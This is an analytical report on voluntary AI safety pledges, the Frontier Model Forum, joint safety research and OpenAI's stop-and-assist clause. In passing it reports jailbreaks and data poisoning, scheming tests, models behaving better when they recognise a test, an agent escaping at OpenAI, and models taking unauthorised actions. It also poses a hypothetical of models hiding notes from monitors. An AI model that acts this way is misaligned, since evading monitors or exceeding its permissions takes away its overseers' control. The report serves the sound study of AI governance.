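The government has since assigned officials to follow up on the pledge. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, adopted its charter on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton will help run a working group on the Accord, while another official builds a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and similar incidents. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes, but attached no penalty. *CFR outlines priorities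 for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards.

On 3 December, 65 days after making their pledges, the companies met with the task force and agreed to deadlines for safety teams, auditors and internal standards. Each company must also draft cybersecurity and biosecurity plans by 31 December, according to The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). By 31 January, each aims to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance. Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026) reports that the companies and the task force will communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group. The six companies and the task force also said in a joint statement on 3 December that recent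 AI advances pose no immediate, widespread threat to existing cryptography.

In its first two months, the Accord mainly produced meetings and more precise promises. None of the deadlines had arrived by early December, so it is too soon to judge compliance. Faisal pointed out that the newly promised controls are supposed to monitor how models behave in "critical areas", which nobody has defined, and that the companies have no date for putting the safeguards fully into practice.

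### Compliance with the 2023 and Seoul pledges

The most systematic study of the 2023 commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all sixteen companies on what each had publicly disclosed about its behaviour. The average score was 52 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent.

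The worst results were for protecting model weights. The average score was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged a little over 50 percent. But companies were scored only on what they made public. A developer with excellent security that discloses nothing about it scores zero, even though it has a legitimate reason to keep the details from thieves. The low average is therefore better evidence that outsiders cannot check the promise than that the companies broke it. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a way others can verify. Low overall scores also need careful interpretation, because several of the sixteen companies were not training frontier models and some of the promises may hardly have applied to them.

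The Seoul pledge is easier to assess because it asked companies to publish a safety framework by the French summit. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted published frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories in December 2025. Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu AI were among those without one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so at most nine of the other seventeen companies wrote one because of the pledge. The deadline seems to have mattered to some of them, since Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the eight days before the French summit or on its first day.

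xAI shows how a company can meet a deadline without keeping the promise behind it. On 10 February 2025 it published a draft that applied only to unspecified future models, and it said that a revised version would follow within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks the Seoul pledge, pointed out in May that xAI had missed its own deadline. The finished framework appeared in August.

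The published frameworks also scored poorly. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best existing practice from all twelve would have reached only 52 percent. Almost none of the companies put a number on the risk they would tolerate or specified the capabilities that would make them pause development. Those are close to the central promises of Seoul, and without them companies have little basis for applying the clause about not developing a model.

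The percentages from the two studies are not comparable. Wang and colleagues measured how far companies had visibly kept their promises, while Stelling and colleagues scored frameworks against a standard from aviation, nuclear power and similar fields that no AI company had agreed to meet. A framework could score 30 percent against that standard and still satisfy a generous reading of the Seoul text.

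### Why companies kept some promises and not others

Companies have most reliably kept promises to publish something, test their own models and set up forums for discussion. The record is worst for promises that let outsiders judge the company or could stop it from doing something profitable. One year after the 2023 commitments, Heikkilä (2024) reported in *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* that red-teaming and watermarking had become more common but outside accountability was still weak.

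Commercial incentives explain a good part of this. Red-teaming finds faults that would embarrass the company after release, and a report on a model's capabilities also serves as advertising, so a developer would probably do some of both without a pledge. The Seoul promise not to develop a dangerous model is harder to keep because a company that keeps it alone falls behind, and companies that break it face no penalty that would offset their advantage. A good record on pledges that suit a company's interests is therefore weak evidence that it would keep one that put it at a disadvantage.

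In July 2023, OpenAI alone pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of superintelligent AI. Keeping the pledge would require diverting chips from products. Kahn (2024) reported in Fortune, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for more. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year.

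Vague pledges also let a company and its critics both claim to be right. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public and published a safety report only some weeks later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google maintained that it was honouring them, and it had earlier described the March version as an experimental release. The Seoul text does not settle whether an experimental release that anyone can use counts as deployment.

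Clearer terms can lead developers to act on a stalled pledge, even if it remains voluntary. At the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in November 2023, leading developers agreed in principle to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had not yet given the British government's testing institute this access. The companies and the institute had not settled which models to test, how much access to give or how long testing could delay a launch. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to give the equivalent American institute access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes tested a new Claude model before its release that autumn, and an OpenAI model soon after.

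The Accord's first audit deadline is measurable but trivial to meet, because a developer only has to hire an auditor, whatever the auditor goes on to examine. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the Accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, limit it to a few easy questions, and still comply as fully as a company that gave a stricter firm full access. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would profit from stricter rules, but the Accord does leave these terms undefined. Her proposed remedies include minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of business ties, and reports that state plainly what the assessor left out.

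The party that receives a pledge can also lose interest in it. Companies made the 2023 commitments to an administration that left office in January 2025. That March, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had removed a page about the commitments from its website. A watchdog group, not the government, had noticed the removal. Anthropic replied that it still stood by the commitments, and there is no sign that it changed its conduct.

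### Do weak pledges lead to laws or delay them?

The best argument for weak pledges is that lawmakers can copy them. It is easier for a legislature to require what the leading companies have already promised or begun to do. The clearest example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which is close to what companies had promised in Seoul. It also forbids them to make materially false statements about their compliance, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law now requires a framework from xAI, which had been six months late with its finished version.

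The pledge also made the bill easier to accept. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, partly because the bill formalised things that it and other developers were already doing. The pledge's influence may extend beyond California, since *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) argues that the state's choices in implementing the law affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. California might have regulated frontier AI without the Seoul commitments, but probably not in this form. Copying a pledge into law can also copy its weaknesses. Like the Seoul commitments, SB 53 leaves companies a lot of freedom over where to set their thresholds.

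In 2024 the California senator Scott Wiener defended an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, by arguing that most of what it required was safety testing that large developers had already committed to. Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. Companies that make a voluntary promise may strongly oppose a legal duty to keep it because they would lose the freedom to change their minds.

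Critics of weak pledges worry that a government will accept them as a substitute for law. The Accord comes closer to being such a substitute than earlier pledges did. Basu said it made industry self-regulation Washington's official response to the worst run of AI safety failures so far. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start". The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting two weeks later.

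It is harder to show that the Accord delayed anything. Trump opposed new safety rules before anyone drafted the Accord, so Congress might not have passed a law even without it. Better evidence of delay would be a legislator dropping a bill, or the White House withdrawing support for one, because the companies had signed. The task force's charter gives it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. By then both of the Accord's deadlines will have passed, and the government will know whether the six companies each hired an auditor and convened a board committee on time.

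## The Frontier Model Forum, information sharing and joint safety research

The commitments that AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 included sharing information about risks with governments and each other. Five days later, on 26 July, four of those companies, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced the Frontier Model Forum, which could help them do this. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and these six were still the only members in the summer of 2026. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that neither SpaceXAI nor any startup is a member. No Chinese developer is a member either.

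The Forum is a non-profit in the US tax category for business associations. Its members fund it through fees and have representatives on its board, and it does not lobby, according to its *Our mission* page. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If the six members split the 2025 figure equally, each paid about $500,000, less than some of them pay a single senior researcher.

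Most of what the Forum produces is advice. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports from October 2023 to July 2026. They cover topics such as what counts as red-teaming, how to measure the computing power used in training, and when a model's knowledge of biology calls for stronger safeguards. Companies need shared definitions to compare test results. But members do not have to follow the advice, and their own safety frameworks were among those that Stelling and colleagues graded poorly.

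### The information-sharing agreement

In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share information that they would not necessarily publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that let someone get around a model's safeguards. They include jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden answers, and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the training data.
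- **Threats** are attempts to steal or tamper with a model, along with information about who is behind them and how they operate.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or acting without human control.

If Google finds a prompt that gets its model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, it can pass the prompt to the other five members, who try it on their own models and fix any that fail. This helps because jailbreaks that work on one company's model often work on another's. The information goes only to members, in confidence, and the public may never hear of it. The categories of shared information don't include release dates, prices or training methods as such, and the Forum's lawyers have tried to keep the exchange within antitrust law.

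Information sharing is voluntary, so members are free to read every warning without ever sending one. The agreement therefore relies on goodwill and on members expecting others to share in return.

Before the agreement, the Forum tested the idea by briefing researchers at other member companies on jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's misuse reports. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had since exchanged information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the channel to develop guidance and test data for prompts with both harmless and dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity. The Forum planned a trial with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. The update gives no count of warnings and no example of a member fixing a flaw because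 of one. Some of this detail has to be withheld because attackers can use a flaw once it is described, but outsiders therefore have only the Forum's word that the exchange works.

The best-known use of this information sharing concerns distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Developers distil their own large models to make cheaper ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* brief explains that distillation becomes adversarial when another company does it at scale against the original developer's terms, and that the copy can then have the original's abilities without its safeguards. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts.

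Two months later, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, gave a House subcommittee a more modest account. He testified that members had needed "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Both accounts can be true if members exchange signs of an attack and then each responds alone. For example, OpenAI might notice thousands of accounts on one network sending similar prompts and tell Anthropic what to look for, and Anthropic could then find and close suspicious accounts on its own service. A joint decision to limit who may use new models would go much further. Just Security says flatly that American companies are not collaborating to stop distillation. Its writers helped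 develop a bill that would relax antitrust law, so they have a reason to stress the obstacle, but Meserole's testimony supports their claim about countermeasures.

There is less evidence about accidents. OpenAI publicly disclosed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, so its rivals would have learned of it without the Forum. It is not known whether they received technical details earlier in private. Developers can also warn officials directly. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes informal briefings in which a company tells an agency about a new capability or early red-teaming results. The signatories of the White House accord are also to use the Forum as their channel to the government's task force, although two of them, SpaceX and Nvidia, were not members in the summer.

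### Why safety research needs pooling

Safety research is much more expensive than sending a warning about a jailbreak, and companies have a standard economic reason to do too little of it. A published safety method is a public good, meaning that any number of companies can use it without using it up and its inventor cannot exclude any of them. Before publication, the inventor can still keep the method secret or share it with a chosen group, as the Forum's members do with their warnings.

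Suppose a project to detect deception in AI models costs $10 million and would be worth $4 million to each of five developers, or $20 million in total. A developer that paid for it alone would lose $6 million, so none does. If all five split the cost, each pays $2 million and has a net gain of $2 million. The table shows what happens if some refuse to pay but the project goes ahead anyway and everyone can use the results.

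| Developers that pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain for a payer | Net gain for a non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $2m | $2m | (none) |
| 4 | $2.5m | $1.5m | $4m |
| 3 | $3.33m | $0.67m | $4m |
| 2 | $5m | −$1m | $4m |
| 1 | $10m | −$6m | $4m |

A developer that refuses to pay does better than one that pays, as long as at least three others still take part. The others could threaten to cancel the project unless all five contribute, but the threat is hard to believe because, after one refusal, the remaining four would still rather pay $2.5 million each than have no project. If a second developer refused, the remaining three would also carry on, but one more departure would end the project. Every developer would therefore like to be one of the two free-riders, and haggling over who pays could delay a project that all five want.

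These figures include only the research's value to the companies. A $25 million project would not be worthwhile even for all five together, though it might be worth far more than that to the people a disaster would hurt. Pooling the companies' money cannot solve this problem, which is a reason for governments and charities to contribute.

### Findings that also make models more capable

Many results of safety research also have other uses, contrary to the example's assumption. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, an early joint paper by two leading laboratories. They wanted a way to give AI systems goals that people can recognise but cannot write down. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one. A model learned to predict their choices, and the robot was trained to score well on those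 predictions. After about 900 comparisons the robot had learned to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in code. OpenAI later used the same approach to build ChatGPT, which set off the commercial race that safety researchers now worry about.

One rough way to sort findings is by whether a company that cared only about revenue would pay for them. It would pay to reduce invented facts, because customers dislike them, and to make models follow instructions. It would have much less reason to pay for a test of whether a model can help someone make a virus. Findings can also move from one group to the other, since an unscrupulous developer could use a test of a dangerous skill as a training target.

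Developers are more willing to fund research that has commercial value, but less willing to share it. If the finding in the example were worth $12 million to a developer that kept it secret, but still $4 million to each of the five if everyone had it, one developer would fund the project alone and make $2 million. It would not publish, because publishing would cost it $8 million, even though the five together would gain $8 million. In principle the other four could buy the finding for between $8 million and $16 million, but they cannot judge what it is worth until they have seen it, and after that they no longer need to buy it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962. Pooled funding therefore works best for research that makes little money for anyone.

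### Shared funds, tools and papers

The $12 million AI Safety Fund has mostly paid for research of that kind. The Forum's four founding companies set it up in late 2023 with philanthropic backers including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. A first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients. A second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients for work on biological and cyber risks, AI agents and synthetic content. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced its own closure. The Forum has managed the fund since, so an association that the companies control now oversees grants for research on their own products.

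One of the fund's grants helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio built from 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, many with photographs from real experiments. Expert virologists answered about 22 percent correctly in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 percent. A good score does not prove that a model could guide an amateur through dangerous work. Any developer can now use the test, and none would have earned much by building it. Another grant went to Nemesys Insights for about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons. In late 2025, that set was still awaiting a review of whether publishing it would be dangerous.

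Governments run similar pooled funds. The UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million and partners including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, bringing the total to £27 million, and the project announced grants to 60 research teams. The total is more than twice the size of the companies' own fund but far less than the cost of training frontier models.

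Companies also share safety work without any pool. Anthropic released Petri, a program that tests models for misaligned behaviour, as open-source software. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the British institute then built its own tool on Petri to create tests that look more like real work inside an AI company. Realism matters because models sometimes behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic needed no promise in return, and it gains if outside testers find problems its own staff missed.

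Researchers at rival companies also write papers together. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argues that developers can catch some bad behaviour by reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer. It warns that changes in training could make this reasoning unreadable or misleading, and asks developers to take that into account. The Forum published a brief on the subject in January 2026. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr and colleagues, also from several rival laboratories, describes attacks that broke 12 published defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks, most of them more than 90 percent of the time. Such papers require little trust between companies, because the researchers share ideas and public results while each company keeps its weights and training data private.

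### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models and published the results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its models' external safeguards, such as filters on user prompts, so that the tests would show how the models themselves behave. OpenAI accessed the Claude models through Anthropic's public developer API and compared them with its own models in four areas.

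| Area | What OpenAI tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Whether a model keeps to its developer's instructions when a user tries to override them | Claude did as well as o3 or slightly better |
| Jailbreaking | Whether tricks can defeat the safeguards trained into a model | Claude did worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Hallucination | Whether a model invents facts when it cannot look them up | Claude refused up to 70 percent of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused fewer but invented more |
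| Scheming | Whether a model acts deceptively in staged situations | o3 and Sonnet 4 did so least |

In its half of the joint tests, Anthropic found no model seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Anthropic rated o3 the most robust of OpenAI's models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, such as giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

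These results are a poor guide to whose models were safer. In one test, OpenAI gave Claude conversations that people had found by looking for failures in particular OpenAI models. This favours Claude, which may fail in different conversations. The automated grader also made mistakes. In one jailbreak scenario, Claude had seemed to do worse than o3 but matched it after the errors were corrected. OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions. The exercise was more useful as a check on each company's tests. Anthropic's tests included situations such as whistleblowing, which were less central to OpenAI's research, and its finding about cooperation with misuse pointed to a weakness that OpenAI was already trying to fix.

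The findings also could not delay a launch, because every model tested was already on sale and OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the results came out. A rival that tested unreleased models would have more influence, but it would also learn what its competitor was about to sell.

Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI argued in an interview, reported in OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, that such cooperation was becoming more important as AI entered a "consequential" stage. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published a second round of tests. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* notes that Anthropic had withdrawn access from OpenAI after a dispute over its terms of use. TechCrunch reported that the access belonged to a different OpenAI team, and Zaremba said the withdrawal was unrelated to the joint tests. Even so, a company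 that needs a competitor's permission to test its models can lose that permission over an unrelated dispute. Government institutes, which already test both companies' models before release, are less exposed to that problem.

### Proposals for a joint laboratory

Grants and short exchanges leave the most sensitive work inside each company. Outside researchers rarely see a frontier model during training, when some faults first appear. A joint safety laboratory would have its own staff and computing power, and access to the members' models. Ho and colleagues proposed an international version in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), modelled on large scientific collaborations such as CERN, the European physics laboratory. They also raised two of the main objections, that developers might refuse access to their models and that the project might draw safety researchers away from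 them.

The chip industry faced a similar secrecy problem. In 1987, 14 American chipmakers founded SEMATECH, a research consortium that received up to $100 million a year from the US government. Members were reluctant to reveal the manufacturing methods they competed on, so the consortium moved towards improving the machines they all bought from suppliers. A joint AI laboratory might likewise end up working on things every developer needs and none sells, such as monitoring software and ways to protect weights from theft. That would be useful, but it would leave out much of alignment research, which depends on how each company trains its models.

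Staff are scarce too. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for a joint laboratory can work for everyone's benefit, but can no longer object in the meeting where OpenAI decides whether to release a model. Companies could lend people for a year or two, as SEMATECH's members did, although a lent researcher may return knowing a lot about rivals' methods, or may not return. Members might also cut their own research spending. Irwin and Klenow estimated in 1996 that SEMATECH's members together cut theirs by about $300 million a year. That was a saving if it came from avoiding duplicated work, but some duplication is valuable in safety research because a second team may catch what the first one missed.

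The hardest question is who would control a joint laboratory. The Forum's board consists of its members' representatives, and a laboratory run the same way would need the companies' consent to study or publish anything embarrassing to them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic face the same problem with the standards body they are planning. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that they first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order providing for it lacked support inside the administration. Their model is FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers, but a federal agency supervises FINRA, and the plan reported in September has no such supervisor. A joint laboratory could reduce the problem by giving outsiders a majority on its board and securing a guaranteed budget for several years, though the companies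 would then be less willing to share their secrets with it.

### When a warning gives away a capability

Suppose a developer finds a cheap change in training that lets its models work for days on a single task without losing track. The models also start leaving notes for later copies of themselves, in a form the company's monitors cannot read. Rivals need to know, since any of them might find the same change and miss the notes. But a full warning would describe the change, which would save a company that has not found it months of work.

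The Forum's agreement covers this case, because models acting without human control are a capability of concern, but it does not require the developer to disclose what it knows. A March 2025 Forum brief on biological tests suggests a way to divide the information into what anyone may know, what only trusted experts should see and what the company should keep private. The developer could publish that long-running models may leave hidden notes, give other members a test that detects them and keep the training change to itself. A rival could then check its own models without learning how to copy the advance.

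Dividing the information will not always work. The test might miss hidden notes in another company's models if they look different, and then only knowing the cause would help. Even a vague warning reveals to competitors that somebody has solved the problem of long tasks and gives them a hint about where to look.

The rivals that most need the full warning already use the change, so they would learn nothing of commercial value from it. Ideally, the developer would warn only them, but it can't ask which rivals use the change without revealing the secret. A trusted intermediary could solve this by having each company describe its training methods in confidence, then passing the warning only to companies whose methods matched. A government institute is a better candidate than the Forum, which answers to the same companies, but companies also worry about what happens to secrets they give to the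 state. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, asked for clear rules on when information that companies voluntarily give to agencies could become public.

Without an intermediary, the developer has to weigh its own losses. Suppose it would lose 2 points of competitive advantage by revealing the change, and 10 points from damage and new restrictions if a rival had an accident. It gains from giving a full warning only if the warning lowers the chance of an accident by more than 20 percentage points. If the same accident would cause total losses of 100 points across everyone affected, the warning would be worth giving if it lowered the chance by more than 2 percentage points. For reductions between 2 and 20 percentage points, a self-interested company withholds a warning it should give, and a voluntary agreement gives it no reason to do otherwise.

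## Promises to stop competing and assist a rival

A developer that had stopped competing would have no advantage to protect, so it could share even a warning that reveals a capability. In its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. It was worried that the last stage of development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. No other frontier developer appears to have made such a promise.

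The clause's conditions are all loosely defined. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which leaves room to argue about whether a model that cannot do physical work counts. It doesn't define "value-aligned" or specify who would judge it. Outsiders could look for evidence that a project is "safety-conscious", such as delayed releases and published test results, but the Charter sets no minimum standard. OpenAI wrote only that a typical trigger "might be" "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It left the rest to case-by-case agreements, so the two companies would have to negotiate staff, money and control when they had the least time.

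The Charter also states that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because advocacy alone would not be enough. This is compatible with the promise to stop competing and assist a rival, but a company that has spent years and many billions of dollars trying to lead is badly placed to decide when to keep that promise.

### What has become of the clause

In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still listed the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. Its paraphrase was a little weaker than the original, since it referred to assisting other organisations "to advance safety".

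OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, when it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, had earlier listed the stop-and-assist promise among the safeguards at stake and marked its fate as unknown. The promise formally survived. According to Delaware News (2025), the state's attorney general required the new company to use the principles in the Charter to carry out its mission. This requirement seems to cover the stop-and-assist clause, which is part of the principle on long-term safety. That gives the clause more legal weight than an ordinary company policy, although a rival could not sue OpenAI for ignoring it. It is unclear what would happen if OpenAI rewrote the Charter.

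The newer *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) contains no promise to stop competing. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, which companies could do while remaining rivals. He also promises to be open about when and why OpenAI's principles change. The Charter, including its stop-and-assist clause, was still on OpenAI's website two months later, in June.

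On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all laboratories accept shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also credit competition with helping to "prevent a concentration of power", which is an argument against inviting rivals to merge. OpenAI does not appear to have withdrawn the 2018 promise, but it has shown no public sign of preparing to keep it.

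### How a promise could prevent the final rush

The model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman can be used to calculate the value of a credible promise to stop competing. With a leader 0.3 ahead and enmity at 0.5, the threat of being overtaken limits the leader to a safety level of 0.6. If the second team had to stop, the leader could choose complete safety. The leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.6 to 1 and the second team's from 0.3 to 0.5, so both would want the promise to hold.

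The second team can do even better by breaking its promise to stand aside. Once the leader moves to complete safety, the second team can overtake it with a safety level just under 0.7. That is worth about 0.7 to the second team, compared with 0.5 for standing aside. A penalty of more than 0.2 would remove the incentive to break the promise. A stake in the leader's success, such as shares or a say in how the AI is used, would also remove it if the stake raised the value of standing aside to 0.7. This is a good reason to pair stopping with assisting, since a company with people and influence inside the winning project has less to fear from that project's success.

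Under a clause like OpenAI's, the second team also decides whether the leader deserves its help, and it gains 0.2 if it decides the leader does not. The team can make that judgment sincerely, since people who founded a company because they distrusted how others would build AI will doubt those others' values, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI.

With more rivals, the leader can rely on the promise even less. If three companies trail the leader and each independently has a 50 percent chance of judging it worthy, all three will stop only 12.5 percent of the time. If each has a 90 percent chance, all three will stop 73 percent of the time. A leader that can't predict whether its rivals will judge it worthy has to race as if they had made no promise.

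### The conditions in late 2026

| Condition | Position in December 2026 | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| A rival is close to AGI | Probably met on Amodei's forecast, not on Hassabis's | OpenAI |
| The rival will get there first | Unclear | OpenAI |
| The rival is safety-conscious | Arguable for Anthropic | OpenAI |
| The rival is value-aligned | Disputed | OpenAI |
| The companies have agreed terms | No public agreement | Both companies |

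At Davos in January 2026, Amodei stood by his forecast that AI would match top human experts in many fields in 2026 or 2027. Hassabis gave even odds of human-level AI by the end of the decade, which is outside the clause's two-year window. The clause also matters only when OpenAI is behind. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath* that OpenAI said its new model had overtaken Anthropic.

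The suggested trigger is ambiguous when several companies are equally close to building AGI. Suppose four developers, including OpenAI, each have a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years and are equally likely to be first. If "success" means building AGI at all, all three rivals meet the trigger, and OpenAI would have to assist three companies that are competing with one another. If it means building AGI first, no rival meets the trigger, because none has more than a 25 percent chance. Matching clauses at all four companies would make the problem worse under the first reading, because each company would have to stop competing and help the others.

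One company's exit would also give the leader little extra time. If Anthropic were three months ahead of OpenAI and four months ahead of Google DeepMind, OpenAI's exit would lengthen Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival from three months to four.

An impartial judge might well give Anthropic a pass on safety, but would find it hard to rank it far above or below OpenAI. Anthropic delayed a training run by at least six weeks, though its models have also taken unauthorised actions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

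Agreement on values looks less likely. In October, Altman described three possible endgames to OpenAI's staff. In one, a single company uses the wealth from self-improving AI to cut its rivals off from computing power. Altman called this the "Eliezer plan", after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and said it was terrible. According to a person familiar with the matter cited in 新智元's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026), people inside OpenAI took the name as a dig at Anthropic. Altman's statement to staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors, reported in The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026), is close to the opposite of the 2018 promise.

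OpenAI's directors would make the final decision. The company's nonprofit parent can appoint and remove them, but according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' website, all but two of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Most of the people judging whether a rival deserved to win would therefore also be running the company that would have to stop competing.

### What OpenAI would hand over

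"Stop competing" could mean anything from ending work on more capable models to shutting down ChatGPT. The narrower reading is more plausible, since existing products bring in revenue and have little effect on who builds AGI first. "Assisting" is harder to define, because each thing OpenAI could offer has a different drawback.

Staff would probably be the most valuable help, especially people who know how to test models and monitor agents. But a company can't make its employees work for a rival. They can instead join a third developer or start a new one, and California law generally does not let employers stop them.

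Computing power is easier to move in principle, but much of it comes from suppliers under long contracts, and those suppliers may have to consent. Code written for one type of chip also needs work before it runs well on another. More importantly, the leader could use the extra chips to go faster instead of making its work safer, unless the agreement reserved them for safety work. If OpenAI merely stopped using its chips, their owners could rent them to a competitor that had made no commitments.

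OpenAI might be most reluctant to hand over its model weights, and the leader might have little use for them. The leader could study the weights, use the model to check its own, or train on its outputs, but it would also have another set of dangerous files to protect. In many cases OpenAI could help almost as much by running tests for the leader without handing over the weights.

Even modest help between rivals requires terms that both sides will sign. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reports that a deal between OpenAI and Anthropic to test each other's models reached the contract stage and then fell through. An agreement to transfer staff and chips would be much harder to reach.

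### The merger approach of November 2023

The nearest real case had little to do with AGI being close. After OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, it approached Amodei about a possible merger with Anthropic as part of an effort to make him chief executive, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*. Amodei declined both the job and the merger, according to TechCentral's *OpenAI board 'approached Anthropic CEO about merger'* (2023).

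Testimony that became public two years later makes the merger idea sound more serious. Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, recalled "excitement" at Anthropic. According to Marketing AI Institute, Sutskever said the talks collapsed because of "practical obstacles", which the institute guesses were investor agreements. This is plausible because Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, while Google and Amazon were backing Anthropic.

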